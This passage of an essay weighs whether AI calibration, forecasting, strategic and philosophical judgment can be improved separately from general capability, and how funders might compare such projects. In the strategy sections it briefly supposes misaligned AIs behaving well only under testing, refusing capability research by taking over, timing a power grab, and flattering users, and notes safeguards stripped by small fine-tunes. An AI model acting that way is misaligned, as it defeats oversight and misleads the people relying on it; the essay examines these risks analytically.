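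Suppose the health ministry's adviser gave 100 events a 90% chance, and 70 of them happened. It gave another 100 events a 10% chance, and 30 of them happened. In the first group, the forecasts score 0.01 for each event that happened and 0.81 for each that didn't, for an average of 0.25. The second group has the same number of errors of each size, so the adviser's overall score is also 0.25. It would have got the same score by saying 50% every time, even though its forecasts clearly contain information about which events are likely.

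In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate what a forecaster knows from how well it states its confidence. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. For each group, let w be its share of all the forecasts, p the stated probability, and f how often its events happened. Let b be the base rate, which is how often events happened across all the groups. Then

Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)² + Σ w(p − f)²

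where Σ means adding up over the groups. The first term is uncertainty. It depends only on the events, and it is largest when they happen half the time. The second term is resolution, or how well the probabilities tell apart the cases that happen from those that don't. The third is calibration error.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's frequency is 0.2 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04. Each stated probability is also 0.2 away from its group's frequency, so calibration error is 0.04 too, which offsets all the resolution gained from the adviser's knowledge.

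| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% and 10% when the truth is 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% and 30% about the same two groups | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorts the events into groups that happen 90% and 10% of the time, and says so | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The adviser can get from 0.25 to 0.21 by looking at its own record and adjusting its numbers, without learning anything new about the events. To reach 0.09, it would have to get much better at telling the events apart.

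Better calibration alone can change a decision. Suppose a ministry will release mosquitoes only if the chance of their crossing the border is below 20%. Its adviser says 10%, so the ministry goes ahead. But events to which this adviser gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time. If the adviser had checked its record, it would have said 30% without knowing anything more about mosquitoes, and the ministry would have waited.

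Calibration alone is not enough. The forecaster that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless to the ministry, because it gives the same answer about every release site.

### Why Brier scores follow capability

A more capable adviser can read more of the ecological literature, notice that a mountain range blocks the mosquitoes' route from one site but not from another, and give the two sites different probabilities, which raises the resolution of its forecasts. Good calibration requires only that the adviser's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and a weak forecaster can achieve that as well as a strong one.

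Resolution also usually has more room to improve. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, without letting the models look anything up. On events after the models' training, Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193, which is uncertainty of 0.215, minus resolution of 0.034, plus calibration error of 0.012. Perfect recalibration would therefore have lowered the score only to 0.181, and any further gain would have required knowing more about the events.

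Exam-style tests can tie the Brier score to capability even more closely. When a model answers a question and states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is right. The base rate is then the model's accuracy, so even the uncertainty term depends on the model. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one with 90% accuracy and constant 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. This helps explain why the Brier score followed accuracy so much more closely than calibration error did in Ren and colleagues' study.

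A funder who judged a calibration project by its Brier score could easily pay for general capability by mistake. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends that when a benchmark mixes accuracy with honesty and calibration, researchers build a separate one that measures only honesty or calibration.

One of Li and colleagues' results seems to contradict all this. Moving from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter one improved the Brier score by 0.024, as expected, but newer Claude models did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The most likely explanation is that the models weren't allowed to look things up. Better analysis helps little without current information, and bots that can search have improved enormously.

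### Recalibrating a model

The simplest repair doesn't touch the model at all. In Platt scaling, someone collects past forecasts whose outcomes are known and uses them to correct new ones. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, then

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + c

where a and c are the constants that best fit the past forecasts. For the ministry's adviser, a is 0.386 and c is zero, which turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%. An a below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, and an a above 1 pushes timid ones away from it. Temperature scaling is similar but fits only one constant. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a rising staircase, which can fit odder patterns but needs more data.

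None of these methods can reverse the order of two forecasts. If the adviser wrongly rated one site riskier than another, that ranking will still be wrong after recalibration. Recalibration is therefore a nearly pure example of changing s without changing C, because the model's knowledge stays the same.

In two seasons of forecasting tournaments, Platt scaling, a formula with two constants, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that a year of AI progress brings the same improvement, though the questions were different, so the comparison is rough. Recalibration can't keep producing gains like this because calibration error can't fall below zero, whereas resolution can keep improving for years.

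Recalibration also needs a record of past answers to similar questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction fitted only to hard questions would make them even more underconfident on the easy ones. The ministry has a worse problem, because its adviser has no earlier forecasts about gene drives to check.

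Developers can instead train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the correct answer. The student copy attempts a question and learns to respond as the teacher copy would. The teacher is confident because it has the answer. The student learns this confidence along with the reasoning, even though it won't have the answer when people use it.

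To fix this, they count how often the student succeeds over several attempts at each training question. If it succeeds three times in ten, they replace the confidence stated in the training text with 30% and leave the teacher's reasoning unchanged. The student then learns to reason like the teacher while stating confidence that reflects its own success rate.

One version of ordinary distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 31% to about 81%, and its average confidence from 90% to 94%. With the remedy, which changes the confidence in the training text, average confidence was 77% instead of 94%, while accuracy was almost the same, at about 80%. This is close to the ideal test of premise 4, because it trains two copies of a model in nearly the same way and measures both calibration and capability. The remedy worked less well on another small model, Olmo-3-7B, which was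 still 23 points overconfident on the science questions, compared with 32 points after ordinary distillation.

Zhang and colleagues argue that making models more capable does not fix their overconfidence, but their figures are more mixed. Ordinary distillation reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on the science questions from 59 points to 13. A model that nearly always claims to be right becomes better calibrated as it is right more often. On tasks that used software tools, accuracy barely rose and the gap stayed above 30 points. Some calibration may therefore come by default in fields that AI masters, but less of it where AI is still often wrong and people need it most.

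Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to penalise bad probabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, this makes models too cautious and less accurate. Someone who wanted wisdom to gain on capability might accept that, but a company selling the model probably wouldn't.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Zhang and colleagues' method could do this for calibration. If developers built it into their standard training, a model's confidence would rise suitably as its accuracy improved, and calibration would need no further help from philanthropists. But the method works best where a computer can check the answers. For open-ended questions, the researchers suggest relying on how consistent the answers are, but an adviser can give very consistent answers about ethics that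 are wrong.

### How well calibrated models are

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Its results are consistent with calibration being loosely tied to capability. Larger models and those that spent more effort on reasoning were generally better calibrated, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several had worse scores than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so developers can't assume that every model needs a correction in the same direction.

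*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports a more dramatic but less trustworthy result. It tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after the models' training. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time, but their average calibration gap ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to almost 40 for GPT-5.2. If similarly accurate models really differed this much in calibration, calibration would be only very loosely tied to accuracy.

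However, GPT-5.2 seems to have misread the instructions. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was yes, and GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. If these figures were its probabilities of yes, it would have answered yes almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, since only 40% of the events happened. It was right 65% of the time, so it had apparently answered no to many questions and then stated its confidence in the no. The figures for the three Chinese models show signs of the same mistake. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 mostly don't, but it was still overconfident at the top of the scale. Of the 20 events to which it gave more than 90%, only 14 happened.

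### AI forecasters against expert humans

Resolution, the other half of forecasting skill, has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent forecasting records. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model in its sample, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported an improvement of 0.015 over a year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for Grok 4.20. These scores adjust for question difficulty and cannot be compared with those from Polymarket.

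By July 2026, the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported parity for another system, but mainly on questions whose answers were already known, where a search can accidentally reveal the answer.

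The July claim has drawn two good objections. First, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute concedes this and has promised a new round for autumn 2026. Second, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is still reasonable.

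The other objection is that an AI can score well on market questions by copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had received and found that 442 did worse. None clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. An adviser that copies a good price will be well calibrated and have good resolution, but it will have nothing to offer the ministry on a question that has no market.

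Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the first of these problems because its professional forecasters compete again each season, and bots can't see their forecasts. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), so zero is a tie. The team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so it typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, −0.26, which corresponds to about 99.7% as much probability. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

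Most of this progress probably came with general capability. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, with the same instructions. The longer-reasoning version forecast better in all eight cases. Better search and better ways of combining forecasts also helped, but general models soon catch up. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) put ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

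### From forecasting to strategy

A strategist needs conditional forecasts, which are more difficult than ordinary ones. The ministry, for example, wants to know what will happen if it releases the mosquitoes this year, and what will happen if it first seeks an agreement with its neighbour. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters and expected it to improve gradually.

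Even with a perfect conditional forecast, the ministry may not know what to do. Suppose countries that sign an agreement before a release rarely have disputes afterwards. Perhaps the agreements prevent disputes, or perhaps only countries on good terms sign them. The forecast "if there is an agreement, there will probably be no dispute" is true either way, but an agreement is worth a year's delay only if it prevents disputes.

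Researchers can hardly ever check causal forecasts, because they see only what happened after the choice that was made. The institute's researchers are trying to solve this problem using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there as many times as they like. This could eventually provide the feedback on strategy that Dai thinks is missing, though a game has fixed rules, unlike the situations governments face. Training on such games might also make an AI better at conquest, since that is one way to win.

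Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor, although some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is a special case. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. An adviser on whether to let AI improve itself would be relying on forecasts of this kind.

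Forecasting also takes the options as given. If the ministry asks its adviser to compare an immediate release with no release, recalibration can correct the probability of a regional ban under each option, and better resolution can show which provinces carry the most risk, but neither will lead the adviser to suggest a trial on an island. Much of strategic insight consists in thinking of options that weren't on the list, and a Brier score does not measure that ability.

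### Dai's case for strategic competence

In February 2026, Dai proposed a pause arranged with AI help. This would require less of AIs than his earlier plan, in which they would help to align their successors. The AIs would only need to be good enough at strategy to recognise that they aren't ready for recursive self-improvement, and wouldn't need to be good at philosophy.

Dai admits that strategy at the highest level, like philosophy, lacks feedback, so training has to depend on human evaluations. But he gives two reasons why strategy may be significantly easier to train than philosophy. First, people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for, since most would agree that a good strategy achieves its goal against opposition, while philosophers disagree about what counts as progress in philosophy. Second, high-level strategy is continuous with lower levels that are easier to train. For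 example, an adviser could learn to schedule malaria spraying teams, where mistakes show up within days, then to run a national campaign over several years, and might carry some of that skill over to a thirty-year regional policy.

The second reason is also the best argument that the work is unnecessary. If skill at lower-level strategy carries over to the highest level, then companies that train AI to manage projects and negotiate contracts will improve its grand strategy without meaning to. Goldhaber and several people who replied to Dai expect something like this. But if it doesn't carry over, strategic competence loses one of its two advantages over philosophy. Dai's position is strongest if lower-level skill carries over only with deliberate help.

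Elsewhere he has suggested that help might be necessary because AI companies will probably prioritize operational strategy, the kind used to finish concrete tasks, and neglect grand strategy. That is plausible, since a customer can tell whether a project finished on time. Such neglect would leave work for others to do, but it wouldn't show that anyone knows how to do it without raising general capability. Researchers could investigate by training one copy of a model on thousands of small strategic problems with known outcomes and another on the same amount of mathematics. Experienced diplomats could then grade both copies' advice on much larger problems without knowing which copy gave it.

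Dai has also speculated that AI could speed up strategy and philosophy much more than science and technology, because strategists don't have to wait for experiments. This is in tension with his worry about missing feedback. An AI could produce strategic arguments faster than laboratories produce results, but without feedback it might produce bad arguments just as quickly, and people would struggle to tell them from good ones.

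Another objection is that companies may train AIs to stop giving unwelcome advice. One person who replied to Dai expected developers to keep applying reinforcement learning to AIs that protest against self-improvement until they stop protesting and resume work. Another feared that this might succeed and produce AIs biased against accurate assessments of the risk. Such an AI could be an excellent strategist on every subject except the one Dai wants its help with. Preventing this would require developers to shape the AI's disposition, which they have been much better at changing than strategic skill when they wanted to.

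Some writers have proposed instead that AIs should refuse to do research on making AI more capable. Dai prefers AIs that argue, persuade and advise while people arrange the pause, which keeps the decision with people. The first critic doubted there would be much of a choice, and thought that in most futures where AIs successfully refused, they would have done so by taking over.

The most important limit on the plan is Dai's warning that better strategy would help misaligned AIs take over. He therefore recommends the work to people who are relatively confident that these AIs will be aligned but worry about what comes afterwards. That confidence is hard to justify, partly because a misaligned AI with good strategic judgment would avoid misbehaving during a test, so progress on the project would make alignment harder to check.

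### Sycophancy and philosophical competence

Resistance to sycophancy is closer to calibration than to strategic insight. In the 2024 correlations, more capable models were less resistant, but Chen and colleagues' automated researcher improved resistance with brief training. That improvement is much better evidence of separability than anyone has for strategic insight.

Sycophancy also damages calibration in a way that Platt scaling can't repair. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the release will succeed, and the adviser says 85% to a minister who wants to go ahead and 55% to one who doesn't. The two forecasts average 70%, but both ministers are misled. A correction formula that uses only the stated number will adjust this 85% just as it would an 85% based on the evidence. Developers have to remove the sycophancy, or at least test whether the adviser gives the same probability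 to people who hope for different answers.

Philosophical competence belongs with strategy, but it is less uniform. The weak kind concerns empirical questions that nobody can yet test. It is close to forecasting and will probably improve with general capability for the same reasons that resolution does. The strong kind concerns questions such as the value of a species, and it has no Brier score because no outcome ever shows whether an answer was right. It also lacks a clear target, which was Dai's first reason for hope about strategy. Even if AIs do develop this competence, Carlsmith's worry about whether they will be disposed to use it remains.

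The components also differ in how much harm they could do. A brilliant strategic adviser can help a general plan a better invasion, whereas a well-calibrated adviser mostly helps the general judge how likely the invasion is to fail. But calibration could also help a misaligned AI wait to seize power until it was likely to win, when an overconfident one might have tried too early and been caught. Philosophical skill could help somebody build a persuasive case for a terrible ideology, although people with little philosophical skill have also done this.

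In the table, "measured" marks cells that rest mainly on experiments or benchmark scores, and "argued" marks those that rest mainly on reasoning.

| Component | Does it rise with general capability? | Can developers move it separately? | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Measured: weakly and unevenly | Measured: yes, by correcting stated probabilities or by training | Argued: low, but it would help a misaligned AI judge its chances |
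| Resolution in forecasting | Measured: yes, when models can search for information | Argued: somewhat, through better search, but general models catch up | Argued: moderate, since it improves anyone's plans |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Measured: no, it fell as capability rose in 2024 | Measured: yes, with brief training | Argued: low |
| Strategic competence | Argued: largely, though less at the highest level | Argued: perhaps, by building up from lower-level strategy | Argued: high, especially if the AI is misaligned |
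| Weak philosophical competence | Argued: probably | Argued: probably, by training on questions with hidden answers | Argued: low to moderate |
| Strong philosophical competence | Argued: disputed | Argued: unknown, and possibly too hard | Argued: moderate, through persuasive bad arguments |

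## Improving judgment without a separable trait in the model

Decisions might improve even if a model's wisdom depended only on its general capability, which is a serious problem for the claim that the strategy needs separable wisdom. For example, two health ministries could buy the same AI adviser and decide differently about whether to release the mosquitoes. One has its own ecologists check the advice for mistakes and postpones the release, while the other reads only the first page and goes ahead.

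The worked example assumed that decisions are exactly as good as the adviser's judgment. To drop that assumption, let D be the quality of the decisions people make with AI, and let u stand for how they use it, including whom they ask, how they check the answers and how much computing they pay for. Then

D = g(W, u)

Suppose that a model's wisdom, W, is always its capability, C, minus 20, and that nobody can change this. Suppose also that the quality of people's decisions is D = W + u, where u is the effect of how people use the model's advice and is zero by default. When AI becomes dangerous in year 3, W is 110 and people need decisions of quality 120. Institutions that raised u by 10 would close the gap without changing any model. But u can also be negative, as it is for a ministry that ignores good advice.

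There are at least four ways to try to improve judgment without a separable trait in the model. People could get better at knowing which advice to trust, build tools around the model, use more computing power on hard judgments, or train models so that good judgment grows with capability.

### Trusting the right advice

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden considers it no less important to get people to use what AI discovers, and to trust it as much as it deserves, than to make AI better at understanding the world.

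It is fairly easy to get people to trust AI, but much harder to get them to trust it only when it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 doctors' answers to medical cases with and without a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% without any change to the model. When the advice came with a source that supported it, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting source, compared with 92% when it didn't.

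Good corrections become 43 percentage points more common and bad ones 57 points more common. If the sources caused both changes, they help only when the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where either the doctor or the model is right but not both. At 57%, the added good and bad corrections are equal in number. The sources may not have caused all of the change, because the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the advice convincing may have judged generously.

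Explanations have a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied on them more when the predictions were accurate. Adding explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so their decisions didn't become more accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares aids for checking an AI's answers against a document. People who read a language model's explanation trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors than people who had only the document. Another aid, which didn't recommend a verdict, tended to make people trust the AI too little.

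This route therefore needs people's discernment to be separable from their trust. Finnveden calls the corresponding property of an AI "asymmetric persuasion", meaning that the AI is much better at persuading people of true things than of things in general. Independent evaluators could measure this by having people talk to an AI about a subject and then answer questions on that subject. If they do worse than people who never talked to the AI, the AI is probably misleading them. Evaluators could also check whether the AI contradicts itself to different audiences, or becomes evasive when its developer has money at stake.

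Most people can't check such evaluations themselves, so Finnveden wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to do it. Groups with different politics could also train their own truth-seeking AIs and check whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be reassuring, but it would be weaker evidence than it looks if the AIs had all learned from similar text.

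Setting this up early would help. Finnveden suggests that people may accept a new method more readily before they know it will contradict them. The ministry and its neighbour might agree today on which adviser to consult about gene drives, but once the adviser has sided with one of them, the other will no longer want to agree.

All this probably adds little to AI capabilities, because evaluating an AI doesn't train it. It will likely still add some, since companies can sell more of a product that people trust and spend the money on better models.

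Misuse is the bigger danger, because anyone who wants to persuade people would want to own the adviser the public trusts. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, one of the doubts Goldhaber raises about his own proposal is "truth-washing", in which many groups say that their AI is truthful and people can't tell which of them are right. Finnveden suggests forbidding companies to pay for favourable treatment by other companies' AIs, but warns that a law against AI falsehoods could become a political weapon. Several evaluators with different loyalties are better protection than one official judge of truth. Finnveden also thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get good advice at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

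### Tools around the model

When Dai asked how AI could reason well in fields with little data without becoming much more capable in general, Goldhaber agreed that good epistemics would not outpace capability by default. He saw three possible remedies: changing how AI learns so that it needs less data, investing heavily in data and feedback on good fuzzy reasoning, or building extensive scaffolding. Scaffolding is software built around a model. For example, it can divide up a question, fetch evidence and have other copies of the model criticise the answer.

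Only scaffolding avoids the need for a separable trait in the model, because it can leave the model unchanged. The prospect of models learning from less data frightened Dai because it would help with almost everything. Feedback on fuzzy reasoning would change s, so it is an ordinary attempt to make wisdom separable, and Goldhaber had no ready examples of it.

Goldhaber pointed to a competition run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) as a possible source of prototypes. It offered about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of knowledge that others can check and extend. Entrants had until July 2026 to try their methods on three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people.

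The COVID-19 question shows why such tools might help. Six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence reached results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. More intelligence might not have settled this, but a good map of the arguments could show which few assumptions cause most of the disagreement. FLF argues that thorough investigations depend less on exceptional insight than on diligence, an open mind and a lot of time, and AI can supply the diligence cheaply.

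The competition's *Judging Criteria* ask whether an entry does meaningfully better than an off-the-shelf research tool or a top coding agent on the same questions. This is the right comparison for the wisdom strategy because it measures only what the entry adds to AI that people already have. The comparison would have to be repeated with each new generation of models.

It also leaves out spillover. Goldhaber is probably right that scaffolding is less likely to improve the underlying model, but the danger comes from the whole system. One critic of work on AI epistemics pointed out that good research is largely working out what the problem is, what people already know and what follows from it. Better epistemics might therefore add nearly as much to capability, although the critic doubted that the gains would be quite equal. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, used extensive scaffolding to get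 better scientific hypotheses out of an older Gemini model.

This route works only if the tool improves judgment by more than one would expect from its effect on the system's other work. Researchers could test this by running the same scaffolding on policy questions and engineering problems. If it raised both scores by 10, its differential effect under W = C − 20 would be zero, even though no model had changed.

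Someone else suggested to Dai that the trade-off would be smaller if developers deliberately built tools to improve the strategic competence of human groups. This addresses Dai's worry about misaligned AI well, because such an AI gains less when people do the planning, but it does little to address the worry about people who want to win. For example, Forethought imagines strategic awareness tools that would give everyone forecasts, scenario planning and automated analysis of public information, all of which would also be useful to a government planning an invasion.

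Some tools are harder to abuse. In a Forethought interview, Cotton-Barratt and the researcher Rose Hadshar discuss whether coordination technology is more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion. They also discuss automated arms inspection, which would verify that a country is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. The ministry and its neighbour could use something similar, such as traps on both sides of the border that report only whether they have caught an altered mosquito. Inspection of this kind helps governments that intend to keep their promises much more than those that don't, while a general planning assistant helps both.

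### Spending computing on judgment

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, April 2026) considers how automated research could make good tools cheap to build for anyone with enough computing. Two years earlier, the main obstacle had been the quality of the models. By 2026, it was more often that nobody had built useful tools that were already possible. Once AI can do most of the design, engineering and experiments, a company, government or philanthropist willing to pay for computing could have strong tools quickly.

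On this view, even if judgment depends on capability alone, people still choose what to do with the capability they have. One company might assign a million copies of its model to designing chips, while another assigns half of its copies to working out whether its next model is safe. In an early example, Chen and colleagues had Claude work as an automated researcher on sycophancy, a problem of judgment, and it succeeded in reducing it.

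Using more computing may still do little to improve a model's judgment. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for Forethought, James Tillman discusses models that keep improving when they use far more computing on a task than they did on nearly all of their training tasks. He calls this compute extrapolation and thinks AI companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. It probably goes further in mathematics and cybersecurity than in fields where a model can't easily recognise partial progress.

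Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points to mathematical research but only 2 points to strategic advice. Strategic advice would need five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times as much computing, to gain 10 points. Giving both the same amount of additional computing would widen the gap between them. If strategic advice stopped improving after the first twentyfold increase, no amount of computing would produce the 10-point gain.

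Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect two obstacles besides computing. People have to adopt the tools and trust the right ones, and developers need a way to tell whether a tool is good. This is easy for forecasting tools but hard for conceptual research tools, since people are bad at telling a clarifying argument from a merely satisfying one. If developers reward whatever users find helpful, they may get an AI that is very persuasive about philosophy but not good at it. They could have other AIs judge the answers instead, but then they need to know that the judges' subtle errors will shrink rather than build up over rounds of training.

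This route may also improve judgment too late. AI that can do most of the research on epistemic tools can probably also do a lot of the research on more powerful AI. In the worked example, if AI could build the tools only once C reached 128, people would have about ten weeks to build them, test them and persuade governments to use them before C reached 130. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore recommend starting now on the parts that need human time, such as recording how experts make difficult decisions, and persuading AI companies, governments and large funders that the work deserves computing power.

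Spillover depends on where the computing power comes from. If a company moves chips from making its models more capable to checking its strategy, capability may even rise more slowly. If a philanthropist rents additional chips, the money helps pay for more data centres. The research could also produce general training methods, which others would use for any purpose they liked.

Automation may make misuse easier too. According to Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, and responsible people tend to have more of both. Once computing can replace them, a propagandist with the same budget can build an equally impressive tool. They also fear trust lock-in, where an early tool wins a large following, recommends itself over its rivals and becomes very hard to displace. Their main remedy is infrastructure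 that outsiders can audit, but they also suggest that groups with better incentives and less money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

### Making judgment grow with capability

The three previous routes leave the model unchanged and change how people use it. Deliberate coupling instead changes the model once, so that later improvements in capability also improve its judgment. Ren and colleagues recommend evaluating a safety technique partly by how well it makes safety improve with scale.

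In the worked example, each point of C brings one point of W. Suppose a new training method made each further point bring 1.4. Judgment would still be 80 today, but it would be 122 when C reached 130, and would pass 120 about seven weeks before the danger. Somebody who compared models a few years later might not realize that people had changed s, and might conclude that wisdom had followed capability by default.

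Coupling therefore depends on separability more than the other routes do, but only temporarily. *aiXamine* (2026) provides some evidence that developers have this kind of control. It compares models of different sizes that share a training method, and models that started out the same but were later trained differently. Above a minimum size, a model's safety depended more on its alignment training than on its underlying abilities.

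One experiment shows how a method's value can grow with scale. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with a standard method on models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar requests, the staged training reduced harmful answers by 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points more than the standard method did. The gap widened because the standard method got worse with size, while harmful answers under staged training stayed at about 2–8%. Staged training therefore kept safety from declining but didn't make it rise with capability. The experiment used only one training run at each size, and all three models were very small by 2026 standards.

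Whether coupling lasts depends on how much work it takes to maintain. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as

B = aNᵅ

where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants for that risk and training method. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model and takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows with it. If α is above 1, it takes up a growing share. For a model ten times larger, the effort triples when α is 0.48 and grows about fourteenfold when α is 1.15.

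Canale estimated α by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It was −0.05 for correcting false answers, so larger models needed slightly less computing. It was 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated, and 0.89 for sycophancy, though the sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to say whether the true figure was below 1. The first two results are encouraging, although the effort grew faster among the larger models. Canale also proves that when the effort combines several sources growing at different rates, tests on small models underestimate how fast it will grow in large ones, so something that looks coupled at 8 billion parameters may not be coupled in frontier models.

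The spillover from coupling can be very small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the data from a model's first stage of training improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capability. The method needs no new algorithms, so companies are more likely to adopt it. Coupling requires wide adoption, because a method that only one careful company uses doesn't improve the judgment of its rivals' models.

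Coupling strategic skill carries the greatest risk of misuse, because every new owner of a powerful model would get a better strategist. Coupling mostly protects people who want their AI to be wise, because even if developers coupled honesty as well, a malicious owner could try to strip it out and keep the skill. In an experiment that Canale cites, ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

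### The narrower condition

The first three routes show that the original condition was too strong. Wisdom doesn't have to be separable inside a model, as long as something about how people use the model is separable from its capability. Premise 4 then becomes:

*Some available intervention, in a model or in how people use it, would improve important decisions by more than the general capability it adds would improve them anyway.*

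For an intervention that changes C by ΔC and u by Δu, and doesn't change s, the differential effect is now

g(f(C + ΔC, s), u + Δu) − g(f(C + ΔC, s), u)

This is the earlier formula with decisions in place of the model's wisdom. If its value is zero for every change anyone can make to u, and nobody can change s, then decisions improve only when capability increases, and people who want wisdom to arrive first can only slow capability down.

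The narrower condition is much easier to meet. A funder who thinks AI judgment follows capability can reasonably pay for evaluators, auditable tools or a border-monitoring agreement. But D measures only the decisions people want to improve, so an intervention can satisfy premise 4 and still leave the world no safer if it helps propagandists and invaders just as much. For this reason, discernment is a better target than trust, and arms inspection is a better target than general planning.

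Changing u also works best where people can contribute something the model lacks, such as local knowledge or a way to check the answer. If neither the model nor its users can tell whether a species has value of its own, better institutions can't settle the question, though they can record the uncertainty and postpone irreversible decisions.

People may also stop making the decisions. If AI systems come to run ministries, companies and AI research with little supervision, human discernment will matter less. Tools and extra computing could still improve the AIs' decisions, but the AIs would rely on their own judgment to choose which tools to use and which questions get the extra computing. So the more people delegate, the closer the narrower condition comes to the original one.

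## What partial separability implies for funding

Many projects could meet the narrower form of premise 4, and funders can't pay for all of them. One team might correct a model's stated probabilities, while another trains a model on thousands of small strategic problems. A funder can compare such projects with one estimate:

value = importance × separate gain × missing share − c × spillover

The separate gain is the project's differential effect, which excludes any improvement that comes through capability. Importance is how much each point of the component improves the decisions that matter. The missing share is the fraction of the separate gain that people would still lack without the project when AI reaches the dangerous level. Spillover is the number of points the project adds to general capability, and c is the harm each point does, on the same scale as the benefits. If projects cost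 different amounts, the funder should divide each project's result by its cost.

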